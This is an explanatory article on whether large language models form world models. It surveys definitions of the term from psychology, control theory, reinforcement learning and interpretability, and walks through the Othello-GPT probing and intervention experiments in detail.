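# Do large language models have a world model? Definitions, the Othello-GPT evidence and the problem of an ill-defined term

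## What is the dispute, and what does a reader need to know to follow it?

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a neural network that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next word is. In the first phase of training, its only task is to predict the next word in enormous collections of writing. Trained models can write code and solve logic puzzles, but researchers disagree about what happens inside them when they do. Some think training leaves a network with little more than a very large stock of correlations among words. Others think a network can predict text well only by representing whatever produced it, such as people, places or a course of events, and they call that representation a "world model". Much of the disagreement arises because the term has no agreed definition. Here it is used in the most modest of its usual senses,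 to mean an internal representation of the present state of the process that produces the data.

Suppose two programs are given the moves of a board game, but never the board itself, and must name a legal next move after each one. One program uses a table of which moves tended to follow which in past games. The other keeps a diagram of the board, updates it after every move, and uses it to work out what the rules allow. In a familiar opening both give the same answers, so someone who sees only the answers can't tell which program produced them. Their answers start to differ in positions that no past game contained.

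### Othello, and one opening

Much of the research uses the game of Othello because of Othello-GPT, a small network that Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained only on lists of moves. Two players, Black and White, place discs on a board of 8 by 8 squares. The game starts with two discs of each colour in the centre, and Black moves first. A move is legal only if it encloses at least one opposing disc, meaning that an unbroken straight line of opposing discs, along a row, column or diagonal, lies between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The enclosed discs then flip to the player's colour. When no legal moves remain, the player with more discs wins.

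Li and colleagues name squares with a letter for the row and a number for the column, so C4 is directly below B4. At the start, White has E4 and D5, and Black has D4 and E5. Black can open with C5, D6, E3 or F4. Say Black plays E3. The white disc on E4 is now between black discs on E3 and E5, so it flips to black. White's only remaining disc is on D5, so White's next move must enclose at least one black disc between the new disc and D5. White can play D3 (enclosing D4), F3 (enclosing E4) or F5 (enclosing E5). Say White plays D3, which flips D4 to white.

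| Position | D3 | D4 | D5 | E3 | E4 | E5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | empty | black | white | empty | white | black |
| After Black plays E3 | empty | black | white | black | black | black |
| After White plays D3 | white | white | white | black | black | black |

D6 was a legal opening move for Black because the white disc on D5 stood between D6 and the black disc on D4. Two moves later, D6 is illegal because D4 has turned white, leaving no black disc at the far end of the column. If White had answered with F3 or F5, D4 would have stayed black and D6 would still be legal.

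The Othello move list "E3, D3" does not mention D4, but the colour of the disc on D4 determines whether D6 is a legal move. Such facts make up the latent state, which is the condition of the process at a given moment that the input does not show. State tracking means keeping a representation of that state correct as new moves arrive.

A table could have an entry for "E3, D3" that rules out D6. Memorising is easy for openings this short, but players can fill up to sixty squares in a game. Li and colleagues chose Othello partly because the tree of possible games is far too large to memorise. In a new position, the table program has to rely on looser regularities, such as how often D6 turns up early in a game. These are usually called "surface statistics", meaning correlations among tokens that do not reflect the process behind them. Heuristics fall between the table and the diagram. A heuristic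 is a local rule that gives the right answer in many cases without representing the whole state, such as "if D3 was the last move and D2 is empty, avoid D6". A program with enough of these rules might name legal moves nearly all the time without representing the board as a whole.

### What happens inside the network

A language model works on tokens, which in ordinary text are words or pieces of words. In Othello-GPT each token is a square, and there are 60 of them, since nobody plays on the four central squares. Given the moves "E3, D3", the network computes a probability for each of the 60 squares. The training procedure, called next-token prediction, compares these probabilities with the move that came next in the recorded game and adjusts the network slightly to make that move more probable in that context. It then does the same with the next position, over millions of games. Nobody supplies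 the rules or the information that the tokens stand for squares on a grid.

A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. They stay fixed once training ends, so they are the same for every game the network processes. Activations are the numbers the network computes afresh for each input. This distinction matters when looking for a world model, because whatever the network has learned about Othello in general must be in its weights, while information about a particular game, such as whether D4 is white, can only appear in its activations.

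Nearly all of the models in this debate are transformers, which process tokens in a series of layers. Each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers (512 of them in Othello-GPT) that at first encodes little more than the token's identity and position in the sequence. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network then processes the vector at each position separately. Both steps add their results to the vector instead of overwriting it. The running total, which every layer reads from and adds to, is called the residual stream. Othello-GPT has eight layers. An early layer might add to the vector for D3 the information that E3 came before, a middle layer might add that D4 has turned white, and a late layer might use this to lower the probability of D6. Researchers have two main tools for testing whether anything like this happens.

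A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a chosen property from a network's activations. To build one for the square D4, a researcher runs thousands of games through the network, stores the activations after each move, labels them with the true state of D4 (black, white or empty), and trains the classifier to predict the label from the activations. The researcher then tests the probe on positions that weren't used to train it. If the probe does well on those, the activations carry information about D4.

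A linear probe scores each possible answer with a weighted sum, which means it multiplies each activation by a fixed number and adds up the results. It then picks the answer with the highest score. A nonlinear probe has at least one more stage of computation, so it can detect more complex patterns. Suppose D4 were white exactly when one of two activations was high and the other low. No single weighted sum separates those cases from the rest, but a two-layer probe easily can. The drawback is that a strong enough probe might itself compute the board from traces of the moves.

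Even a very accurate probe doesn't show whether the network uses the information. Researchers test this with an intervention, in which they edit the activations in the middle of a computation and check whether the output changes as predicted. In the earlier position after E3 and D3, for example, they would keep the input the same but alter the activations until the probe's reading for D4 switches from white to black. With a black disc on D4, D6 would become legal for Black and C4 would stop being legal. If the network computes its moves from a representation of the board, the probability of D6 should therefore rise and that of C4 should fall. If the probe had merely found information that the network doesn't use, both probabilities should stay about the same.

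Kenneth Li explained probing and intervention with a parable in The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* (2023). A crow outside a window hears two people call out Othello moves and, without ever having seen the board, starts calling out legal moves of its own. One of the players then finds birdseed on the windowsill, laid out in the pattern of the current game, which corresponds to a successful probe. When a prankster moves some seeds, the crow calls a move that is legal only in the altered position, which corresponds to a successful intervention. Li and his colleagues reported doing the equivalent of both with Othello-GPT's activations. The parable makes probing look more direct than it is, because anyone can see seeds on a windowsill, but finding the pattern in activations requires a classifier trained for the purpose.

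### The two poles

The linguist Emily Bender is one of the longest-standing and most consistent proponents of the sceptical case. *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) defines form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between a form and what a speaker intends to communicate with it. A language model's training data consist only of form. Bender and Koller argue that, without the speakers' intentions, the data hold too little signal for any learner to acquire meaning.

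They illustrate this with an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands. It knows no English but is excellent at statistics, and after listening to the two islanders for long enough, it can predict how one will reply to the other. It then cuts the cable and takes over one side of the conversation. It handles small talk well, but it has never connected the word "coconut" with a coconut. When the remaining islander describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks for suggestions, the octopus can offer only stock praise, and when she needs a weapon against a bear, it can't help.

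Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) went further in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They wrote that text from a language model is not grounded in communicative intent or in "any model of the world". They called such a model a "stochastic parrot", a name still used today, and described it as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probabilities. Bender has since defended the same position, first in a public debate with Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI in March 2025, recorded in the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), and then in an interview in El País, *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026), where she repeated that language models only manipulate form.

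Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and well-known teacher of the subject, takes the opposite view. His open letter, *Does AI Understand the World?*, calls the Othello-GPT work a "compelling demonstration" that language models build world models and do not blindly parrot words. He writes that whether they understand the world is a question for philosophy, because no accepted scientific test for understanding exists, and says only that he thinks they do "to some extent". He is less cautious in moving from Othello to English. He has "little doubt" that models trained on human text also build world models, because some of their behaviour would otherwise be hard to explain, such as following instructions in one language after fine-tuning (further training) on instructions in another. This argument rests on the lack of an alternative explanation, which makes it considerably weaker than an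 experiment in which someone edits the model's internal representation of the board.

Bender and Ng only partly contradict each other. Even if Othello-GPT tracks the board perfectly, Bender and Koller's argument about meaning is unaffected, because Othello moves don't communicate anything, and Li himself declines to comment on whether his crow "understands" what it hears. The 2021 sentence about "any model of the world" is more open to challenge, because it concerns what a network trained on sequences can contain, and researchers can look for that.

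A deeper disagreement is about how much of a process can be recovered from its traces. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and human cognition, quotes the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever as saying that text is "a projection of the world" and that a network that learns to predict it learns a compressed, usable representation of that world. Bender and Koller also treat the islanders' messages as a projection, in this case of what the islanders intend, but they think a listener who cannot test a guess has no hope of working back from the messages to the intentions. Othello allows a test of Sutskever's claim under very favourable conditions, because the list of moves completely determines the board, while no text completely determines the world.

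Researchers at large were also split, at least in 2022. For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed people who work on natural language processing, the branch of computer science concerned with human language. They ran the survey in May and June, some months before the release of ChatGPT. They asked whether some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in a non-trivial sense. Among the 327 recently published authors in the reported results, 51% of those who took a side agreed. The figure was 67% for models that also learn from images or other sensory data. Agreement about text-only models was much higher among respondents in the United States (61%) than in Europe (31%).

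The survey is now dated, and its question was about what a model could do in principle, not about world models. It reached about 5% of the eligible authors. The organisers deliberately left "understand" undefined and told respondents to use whatever definition they thought the field should adopt, so some of the disagreement may be about what the word means.

### Why the answer matters

Even if both kinds of program name legal moves, the difference between them matters in practice because they fail differently. Correlations hold as long as new cases resemble the training data, and Li and colleagues give this as their reason for treating the question as more than philosophical.

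Mitchell collects examples from the years before large language models. One group trained a network to tell malignant from benign skin lesions in photographs, and it did well on pictures like those in its training set. The group then noticed that the network was more likely to classify a lesion as malignant if the photograph included a ruler. In their data, malignant lesions more often had a ruler beside them. Another system seemed skilled at the video game Breakout, but its performance collapsed when researchers shifted the paddle by a few pixels. A language model from 2019 seemed able to judge whether one sentence follows from another, but it relied on superficial cues, such as how many words the two shared, and did far worse on sentences where those cues didn't help.

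Each of these systems had scored well on test data that resembled its training data. The table and the diagram would both achieve such a score, so it cannot show which of them a network has learned. Today's models are far more capable than the ones in Mitchell's examples, and they fail in such obvious ways much less often. That could be because they represent the relevant parts of the world, or because they have vastly more shortcuts, which together cover nearly everything users ask. If the second explanation is right, the models should still fail in sufficiently unusual cases, and good results on the usual ones would not help predict which ones.

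## What does "world model" mean in cognitive science and in AI?

The program that keeps a diagram of the Othello board has a world model in the modest sense used so far, because its diagram shows the present position. Many researchers use the term only if the program could also try out moves that nobody has played, work out where each would lead, and choose between them. One definition Mitchell collects in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* requires representations that "simulate aspects of the external world", and another requires them to preserve the causal structure of the environment, at least as far as the agent's tasks need it. A program could keep a perfect record of the board without meeting either definition.

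Psychologists, control theorists and AI researchers took up the idea of a world model to address different problems. Their versions differ in what the model represents, whether it can simulate events before they happen, and what it is used for.

### Models in the head

In 1943 the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an organism might carry a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* quotes his argument that such a model would let the organism try out alternatives and conclude which is best before it reacts. For example, people know not to step in front of a moving train without having to try it. Prediction is essential to Craik's version, because an organism can't try out alternatives on a model that only records the current state of the world.

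The American psychologist Edward Tolman proposed a more limited kind of mental representation. In 1948 he argued that rats learn a "cognitive map" of a maze, not just a sequence of left and right turns. Part of his evidence came from rats that had wandered through a maze for days without finding food. Once food appeared at the end, they very soon made as few wrong turns as rats that had found food there every day, so they had evidently learned the layout before they had any use for it. Such a map represents where things are and helps the animal find its way, but it predicts nothing until the animal uses it to work out a route.

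Neuroscientists later found cells that could serve as parts of such a map. Place cells, in the hippocampus, fire when a rat is at a particular spot, and grid cells, in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, fire at many spots arranged in a regular grid. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, count both as world models that rats navigate by. They take from this literature the idea of a function from neural activity to some aspect of the real world. A researcher who records from enough place cells can estimate where the rat is, which is much like training a probe on a network's activations.

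In Philip Johnson-Laird's theory of mental models, people reason by building a model of a situation that has been described to them and drawing conclusions from it. Someone who hears that the fork is to the left of the plate, and the plate to the left of the cup, imagines an arrangement that fits and sees that the fork is to the left of the cup. A careful reasoner then looks for another arrangement that fits the description but not the conclusion. A mental model can unfold in time, but it can also be static, as in this example.

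A more demanding version comes from cognitive scientists such as Joshua Tenenbaum and Brenden Lake, who describe people as using probabilistic models of causes. Suppose a cat jumps onto a table and a vase falls off. Someone who knew only that cats and broken vases tend to go together could guess that a vase is at risk when a cat is about, but someone with a model of how the cat pushed the vase can imagine the same scene without the cat and conclude that the vase would still be standing. That conclusion answers a counterfactual question, meaning one about what would have happened if something had been different.

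Tenenbaum (2026), in *Language Is Not All You Need*, uses "rational world modeling" for the whole process in which an agent estimates the present state of the world, the states its actions might lead to, and how good or bad each of those would be. The agent does this partly from memory of similar cases and partly by mental simulation, which lets it make estimates for actions it has never tried. A person's world model also includes other people and rough copies of their world models.

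Tenenbaum thinks brains are built to model the world from the start, even in mice, and he doubts that this ability will emerge from learning to predict patterns in data. He points out that in December 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got a perfect score on the AIME, a hard American mathematics contest for high-school students, but less than 75% on a contest for third and fourth graders. These results would be strange for a person, and they fit his view. But they are only indirect evidence, because a system with a good model of some domains and a poor model of others would also score unevenly.

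In his own proposal, *From Word Models to World Models* (Wong, Grand and colleagues, 2023), the language model only translates sentences into a probabilistic program, which is code that represents possible situations and how likely they are. A separate procedure then uses the program to work out what probably follows. The system as a whole has a world model in the causal sense, but that world model is in the program rather than the language model.

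### Must a good controller be a model?

Some people think the question needs no experiments, because a theorem already shows that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. They are referring to Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby's 1970 paper "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system".

A system is in some state *S*, a regulator makes a response *R*, and the outcome *Z* depends on both, so that *Z* = ψ(*R*, *S*). If the regulator is a thermostat, the response is the heating and the outcome is the room's temperature. Good regulation means keeping the outcome as constant as possible. Conant and Ashby measure the variation in *Z* by its entropy, which is zero when the outcome is always the same and grows as outcomes become more varied.

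Suppose that in one state of the system the regulator sometimes makes one response and sometimes another, and that these lead to different outcomes. One of those outcomes is at least as common overall as the other. If the regulator always made the response that leads to it, the outcomes would be less varied, so the original regulator can't have been optimal. An optimal regulator can therefore vary its response to a given state only if the outcome stays the same, and the simplest optimal regulator doesn't vary it at all. Its response is then a function of the system's state, *R* = *h*(*S*). Conant and Ashby call the function *h* a model.

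The proof assumes that the regulator is optimal, that it has no needless complexity, and that its response can depend on the system's true state. A trained language model meets none of these conditions. It performs well but not optimally, it has an enormous number of weights that nobody has pruned to a minimum, and it receives tokens instead of the state. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg say that defining a model by such a correspondence inspired their own definition, but they think the theorem's premises are highly unlikely to hold in real settings.

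Even if the premises of Conant and Ashby's theorem held, its conclusion would be too weak for this debate. It covers only which response goes with which state, not how the regulator gets from the state to the response. A flawless table of Othello games and a flawless diagram of the board would both count as models by this standard, so the theorem can't distinguish between them.

### Models an agent can practise in

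Programmers wrote world models into early AI programs by hand. Alan Turing's chess program of 1949 kept a model of the position and updated it after every move, as Marcus recounts in *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*. SHRDLU, a system from the late 1960s, used a model of a small world of blocks to answer questions such as whether a pyramid can support a block. According to Quanta Magazine, such models couldn't cope with more realistic settings, and by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them, writing that "the world is its own best model".

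Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by acting, brought the idea back in a form that machines could learn for themselves. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in the survey *World Models*, set it out with a standard piece of mathematics, the partially observable Markov decision process. This describes an agent's situation by seven items, (*S*, *A*, *T*, *R*, Ω, *O*, γ):

- *S* is the set of possible states (here and below, *S* and *R* no longer have Conant and Ashby's meanings), and *A* is the set of actions.
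- *T* is the transition function. *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the probability that action *a*, taken in state *s*, leads to state *s*′.
- *R* gives the reward for an action in a state.
- Ω is the set of things the agent might observe, and *O* gives the probability of each observation in each state.
- γ is a number from 0 up to but not including 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

A world model in this sense is a learned approximation of *T*, and sometimes of *R* and *O* as well. In Othello, the state is the board together with whose turn it is, and the transition function is deterministic because each legal move leads to exactly one new position. In most other settings, the agent can't see the whole state and must infer it from its past observations and actions. It can then use its learned *T* to predict the result of an action it is considering, and repeat this from each predicted state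 for any number of steps. Researchers call the imagined sequence a rollout. The agent adds up the expected rewards along each rollout, discounted by γ, and picks the first action of the rollout with the highest total.

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed adding a "world model" module to a controller long before the deep-learning era, and his 2018 paper with David Ha made the term popular in modern AI. Their agent had three parts. One network compressed each 64-by-64-pixel image into a list of 32 numbers. A second network predicted how that list would change, given the agent's action and a memory of earlier steps. A small controller chose the actions. Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller entirely inside the environment that the model generated, then used it successfully in the actual task.

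A characteristic weakness of such models is that small errors compound over a long rollout. Zidan and colleagues add that an agent may learn to exploit the errors, choosing actions that work only in its imagined environment. They also point out that a useful model can leave out most of what an observer would see. MuZero, a system from DeepMind, reached superhuman level at Go, chess and shogi with a model that predicts only rewards, promising moves and the value of positions, without ever reconstructing the board.

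In all of these systems, the designers decided which component would be the world model and trained it for that purpose. As Li, Viégas and Wattenberg put it, "there is no mystery involved". Nobody gave language models such a component, so it is unclear whether training produced something that serves the same function.

### LeCun's planning module

Yann LeCun won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, spent twelve years as Meta's chief AI scientist, and now chairs AMI Labs, a start-up that builds world models. His proposal for an autonomous agent, summarised in Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), has six modules. The actor module proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the states they would lead to, and the cost module scores the result. The agent searches for the sequence with the lowest cost before acting. The world model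 also fills in facts about the present that the senses don't supply.

The predictions are supposed to be abstract. A driver has to anticipate what the other cars will do, but not how each leaf on the roadside trees will move. LeCun therefore favours an architecture called JEPA, which turns the present and later observations into abstract representations and learns to predict the second representation from the first. These representations can leave out details that are both unpredictable and irrelevant. In *World Models*, the slides of a lecture at Brown University, LeCun (2026) defines a world model as a causal model that predicts the outcome of an intervention on a system. The slides list world simulators, digital twins and video generators among the things that world models should not be. Meta AI's 2022 summary had called the module "a kind of simulator", but only of the relevant part of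 the world, so the change is mostly in wording.

The same slides claim that agents built on language models map a state directly to an action, with "no way to imagine the effect of actions". LeCun has kept to this position. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he told a conference in Paris in July that language models are useful but won't lead to real intelligence. In October he said in Seoul that predicting the next word works well for programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but that most of the real world is much harder to predict than language. IT之家's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), a Chinese report of the speech, quotes his usual comparison that a teenager learns to drive in hours, yet nobody has built a fully self-driving car.

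LeCun has a good case that text is a poor source of physical skill, but it is less clear that he has shown anything about what language models contain. His description fits their architecture, which has no separate predictor for a search procedure to use, but a network could still do some of the same computation in its activations. The driving example also tells us little about whether a network can keep track of a board game or a story. LeCun goes further in his slides and denies that these agents reason at all, which is hard to reconcile with an early slide where he credits AI with writing code and winning at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

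### Generators of video and scenes

Companies also use the name for systems that generate video, which LeCun wants to avoid. NVIDIA's definition, quoted in *'world model' in AI*, describes world models as generative AI models that "understand the dynamics of the real world" and that turn text, images and other input into videos. People disagreed over whether OpenAI's video generator Sora was a world model. Google DeepMind's Genie is closer to the reinforcement-learning sense, because a user can act in the scenes it generates. It learned from unlabelled internet video, with no record of which actions had caused the changes on screen, so it had to infer a set of actions.

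Zidan and colleagues distinguish models that predict observations, such as the pixels of the next frame, from models that predict a compressed hidden state, which usually suit planning better. The difference shows when an object goes out of sight. If a red car passes behind a lorry, a generator that is good only at making plausible frames might show a blue car coming out the other side, even though each frame would look right. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, argues more generally that a generator can produce realistic futures and still be useless for control if it loses track of hidden state or of what actions cause. Conversely, a model can capture everything relevant to a decision and still produce poor pictures.

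Others have tried to define the term more formally. *WorldFoundry* (2026) reserves it for systems that keep a persistent state inferred from observations, predict how that state changes, and respond to actions, which excludes systems that only synthesise observations. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) compares generative models with conventional simulators on criteria including physics, controllability and whether they report the state to the user, and finds the generative models "markedly short of a rigorous simulator". The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li sorts world models by output into renderers, which produce pixels; simulators, which predict states; and planners, which propose actions. The Shanghai group replies that one internal model could produce all three outputs, so one can't tell what the model is from its output.

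The Shanghai group's own definition requires a world model to handle every kind of sensory data, so a model trained only on text does not qualify, whatever its activations may contain.

### A state that researchers can read out

Researchers who study the inside of trained networks use a much weaker definition, under which a network has a world model if they can recover the latent state from its activations in some simple way. Li, Hopkins and colleagues used the term in this sense when they applied it to Othello-GPT. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg have since formalized the definition, deliberately leaving the effects of actions for later work.

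A network that keeps the board correct after every move has not necessarily learned the transition function. A transformer has the whole list of moves available each time, so it could work out the board from that list without updating the previous position. Even a network that does update the board move by move might be able to do so only for moves in its input. To plan, it would also have to apply the transition function to a move nobody has made, and then again to the resulting position.

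In reinforcement learning, Ha and Schmidhuber use "world model" for a whole predictive network, judged by what it predicts. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg note that such a network does not necessarily contain a world model in their interpretability sense. It might predict the next frame very well without any part of it corresponding to the state in a simple enough way.

### Maps, orreries and simulators

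Jacob Andreas, who works on language models at MIT, suggests treating world models as a matter of degree. In a recorded lecture, *Language Models as World Models* (2024), he compares three models of the solar system by the questions each can answer.

A printed map of the planets shows how much farther Saturn is from the Sun than Mercury, and how many Earths would fit inside Jupiter's red spot. The map is better than a table of stored facts because nobody had to write those answers down in advance, but it can't show where the planets will be in three weeks. Something like an orrery, a mechanical model with a crank that moves the planets along their orbits, can show this, and a user can also find the date of the next eclipse with it. But the orbits are built into the gears, so the user would have to rebuild the machine to find out what would happen if Earth and Mars changed places. A full physical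 simulation can answer that question too, but it takes much more computing and more work to specify the starting conditions.

Andreas places language models between the map and the orrery when they generate ordinary text. He thinks they begin to move up the scale when they can use tools or write out intermediate steps. In one experiment he cites as an example, researchers edited a model's activations so that it treated Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, as the head of Apple. The model's representation of Google did not change to match. Andreas likens this to cutting out a piece of a map and pasting it elsewhere, which leaves the rest of the map as it was. He was speaking in August 2024, and models have improved greatly since, so his placement of them matters less now than the scale itself.

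Mitchell applies the scale to the evidence about language models, comparing the geography that researchers find in word statistics to a map, and a model's record of who is doing what in a story to an orrery. She knows of little evidence for detailed causal simulation. She also notes that the analogy is incomplete, because a map is useful to someone who can read it, and nobody has a good account of what does the reading inside a brain or a network.

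### The senses compared

The table applies three tests to each sense. "Not required" means a system could qualify without the feature, though some might have it.

| Sense | Represents the current state | Predicts the effect of actions | Supports counterfactual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craik's small-scale model | Yes | Yes | For alternative actions |
| Cognitive map, place and grid cells | Yes, for locations | Not required | Not required |
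| Johnson-Laird's mental model | Yes, for a described situation | Not required | Yes, if the reasoner builds an alternative model |
| Causal probabilistic model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Conant and Ashby's regulator | Only as a match between states and responses | No | No |
| Learned transition function | Yes, or an estimate of it | Yes | For other actions, but not for changed rules |
| LeCun's planning module | Yes, in abstract form | Yes | For other actions and interventions |
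| Video or scene generator | Not required | Only if a user can act in the scene | Not required |
| Interpretability sense | Yes | Not required | Not required |

An exchange from October 2023 shows how people can disagree because they define "world model" differently. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark had found that they could read the locations of places and the dates of events from a language model's activations. They concluded in their abstract, quoted in the blog post *Do language models have an internal world model?* (2023), that such models learn "literal world models". A critic, Chomba Bupe, replied on Twitter that self-organising maps, a much older kind of neural network, had long produced similar representations, and that it was premature to infer a world model from them. Andreas recalls that the finding started an argument about whether a map is a model at all.

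Suppose both sides accept that the locations are there and that the probe reads them accurately. The language model then has a world model of geography under the definition in the interpretability row, though a rather static one. Nobody has yet shown that it has one under the definition in the row for learned transition functions, because knowing where Paris and London are doesn't tell anyone what happens to a traveller when the tunnel between England and France closes. To resolve the disagreement, the two sides would need to agree on a definition or test whether the model can work out the traveller's new route, since a more accurate probe would not help.

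## What did the first Othello-GPT experiment do and find?

The year before Othello-GPT, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues published a similar experiment with chess in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021). They trained a transformer on 200,000 games, writing each move as the square a piece leaves and the square it goes to. This notation lets researchers test whether the network tracks the board without looking inside it. Given the moves so far and then "f1", the network has to predict where the piece on f1 moves. In one of the paper's examples, that piece is a bishop, which can go to e2, d3, c4, b5 or a6. An answer of g1 would show that the network had not tracked which piece was on f1, and an answer of g2 would show that it had not tracked the piece already on g2.

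Toshniwal and colleagues tested the network more than fifty moves into games, on positions whose move lists it had never seen. It named a legal square 97.7% of the time when given the piece that actually moved next, and 91.9% of the time when given another piece that could have moved. With only 15,000 training games, the first figure was 74.0%. The network behaved much as if it tracked the pieces, but a large enough collection of heuristics might have produced the same answers, and they didn't examine its activations. Li and colleagues, who name this study as a major motivation for theirs, switched to a simpler game and did examine the network's activations.

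### Training on lists of moves

The experiment used two sets of games. The championship set had about 140,000 games by expert players, collected from two websites, with a fifth kept for testing. The synthetic set had 20 million training games and 3.8 million test games, in which both sides played random legal moves. Random games are useful because they contain no strategy. A network can predict only that the next move will be legal, so it does best by dividing its probability among the legal moves.

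Li and colleagues trained a separate network on each set. Both networks had the eight-layer design described earlier, with eight attention heads (attention steps that run in parallel) in each layer. The 60 tokens were only index numbers (A4 was 4 and H6 was 58), and their vectors started out random.

Li and colleagues tested how well the networks had learned the rules by checking whether each network's top prediction was a legal move at each step of the test games. The prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time for the network trained on random games, 5.17% for the one trained on championship games, and 93.29% for an untrained network.

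The gap between the two trained networks has at least two possible explanations. *Large language models learn to represent the world*, a blog post about the paper, first suggested that the network was too small to learn both the rules and good strategy. Its author later thought it more likely that the championship set was too small. Training a third network on an equally small number of random games would have helped distinguish between these explanations.

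Li and colleagues also tested whether the network had memorised its training games by training another one on 20 million random games, none of which opened with C5. This removed a quarter of the game tree, but the network still learned about the C5 square because it could be played later in a game. On unseen test sequences, the network's top prediction was illegal only 0.02% of the time. Even if just a quarter of the test games opened with C5 and all the errors occurred in those games, their error rate would be only 0.08%.

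Some of the boards in this test were not new, because different orders of moves can lead to the same position. But the network receives only moves, so memorizing past games can't explain its performance on unfamiliar sequences. Heuristics could still explain it, because a local rule about D2, D3 and D4 works the same way whatever the opening was.

### Reading the board from the activations

Li and colleagues trained probes on the activations at the latest move, after each of the eight layers. They used 64 separate probes, one per square, each of which had to answer "black", "white" or "empty". If *x* is the vector of 512 activations, the two kinds of probe compute

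linear: *p* = softmax(*Wx*)

two-layer: *p* = softmax(*W*₁ ReLU(*W*₂*x*))

*W*, *W*₁ and *W*₂ are tables of weights that the researchers train, and softmax turns three scores into three probabilities that add up to 1. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which makes the two-layer probe nonlinear.

The simplest baseline is a probe that always answers "empty". The paper gives a figure of 52.95% for this probe in the main text, but a footnote gives its error rate as 47%. The error rate must be the 52.95%, and the 47% must be the share of correct answers. A game starts with four discs and each move adds one, so over a full game an average of about 34 of the 64 squares, or 53%, are occupied, and the probe is wrong about all of them.

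A much better baseline comes from training the same probes on a network with random weights, where their error is between 25% and 29%. The error can be this low without any training because random weights preserve some information about which moves came earlier, and those moves determine which squares are occupied. Guessing the colour of each disc at random, given exactly which squares are occupied, would produce an error of about 26.5%. Probes on a trained network therefore have to do clearly better than this before their results can count as evidence that the network computes the colours.

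The table shows the probes' error rates for five of the eight layers, in percent.

| Network and probe | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 5 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, linear | 26.7 | 27.6 | 28.3 | 28.7 | 28.9 |
| Championship, linear | 24.2 | 23.7 | 23.6 | 23.8 | 24.3 |
| Synthetic, linear | 21.9 | 20.4 | 21.1 | 22.2 | 23.1 |
| Untrained, two-layer | 25.5 | 25.5 | 26.0 | 26.2 | 26.4 |
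| Championship, two-layer | 12.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 | 11.4 | 12.4 |
| Synthetic, two-layer | 11.3 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 4.6 |

The linear probes' error rate never fell below 20%, so they were only somewhat better than chance at telling black from white. Li and colleagues concluded that any representation of the board had no simple linear form. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) later found a linear one by labelling the pieces "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white".

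The two-layer probes were much more accurate. They did best on layer 7 of the network trained on random games, where they misclassified 1.7% of squares, or about one square per board. The probes' second layer helped very little on the untrained network. Li and colleagues repeated the whole procedure 100 times with different random seeds, and the error rates barely changed.

The probes were also most accurate on squares that had last changed a moderate number of moves earlier, and less accurate on those that had changed very recently or long before. Li and colleagues take this to mean that the network is slow to register a change and later loses some of the information.

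They also looked at the probes' weights, which give one vector for each square. When they reduced the vectors to three dimensions and plotted them, those from the trained network formed a bent grid where neighbouring squares tend to be close together. Kenneth Li compares it in The Gradient to a "draped cloth on a ball". This is weaker evidence than the error rates, because the plot for the untrained network also shows a jumbled version of the grid, and the pattern may only reflect correlations between neighbouring squares.

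In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Neel Nanda, who reverse-engineers neural networks, calls the probe results suggestive but far from conclusive. He found the interventions much more convincing.

### Changing one disc

Each intervention starts with a partial game. The network processes it as usual, and the probes read a board *B* from its activations. The researchers then choose a board *B*′ that differs from *B* in a single square, and adjust the activations until the probes read *B*′ instead. The update is

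*x*′ ← *x* − α ∂*L*(*p*(*x*), *B*′)/∂*x*

*L* is the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the probes give the desired board a low probability. Its derivative shows, for each of the 512 activations, how much *L* would rise or fall if that activation increased slightly. Subtracting a small multiple α of the derivative therefore moves the activations towards values that the probes decode as *B*′, and after a number of such steps the probes' output changes to *B*′. Training a network uses the same kind of calculation to change weights, but here the weights of both the network and the probes stay fixed.

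Li and colleagues edited only the vector for the latest move. An edit in one layer is unlikely to be enough, because the vectors for earlier moves still carry information about the original board, and the attention steps in later layers bring it back. In one example, they flipped the disc on C4 after the fifth layer, but after the sixth the probes detected the old colour again. They therefore repeated the edit after every layer from a chosen starting point to the last. After a few rounds, the network no longer reversed the change. In their 2025 paper, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg add that several layers may use and update a representation of the board, because the layers share the residual stream.

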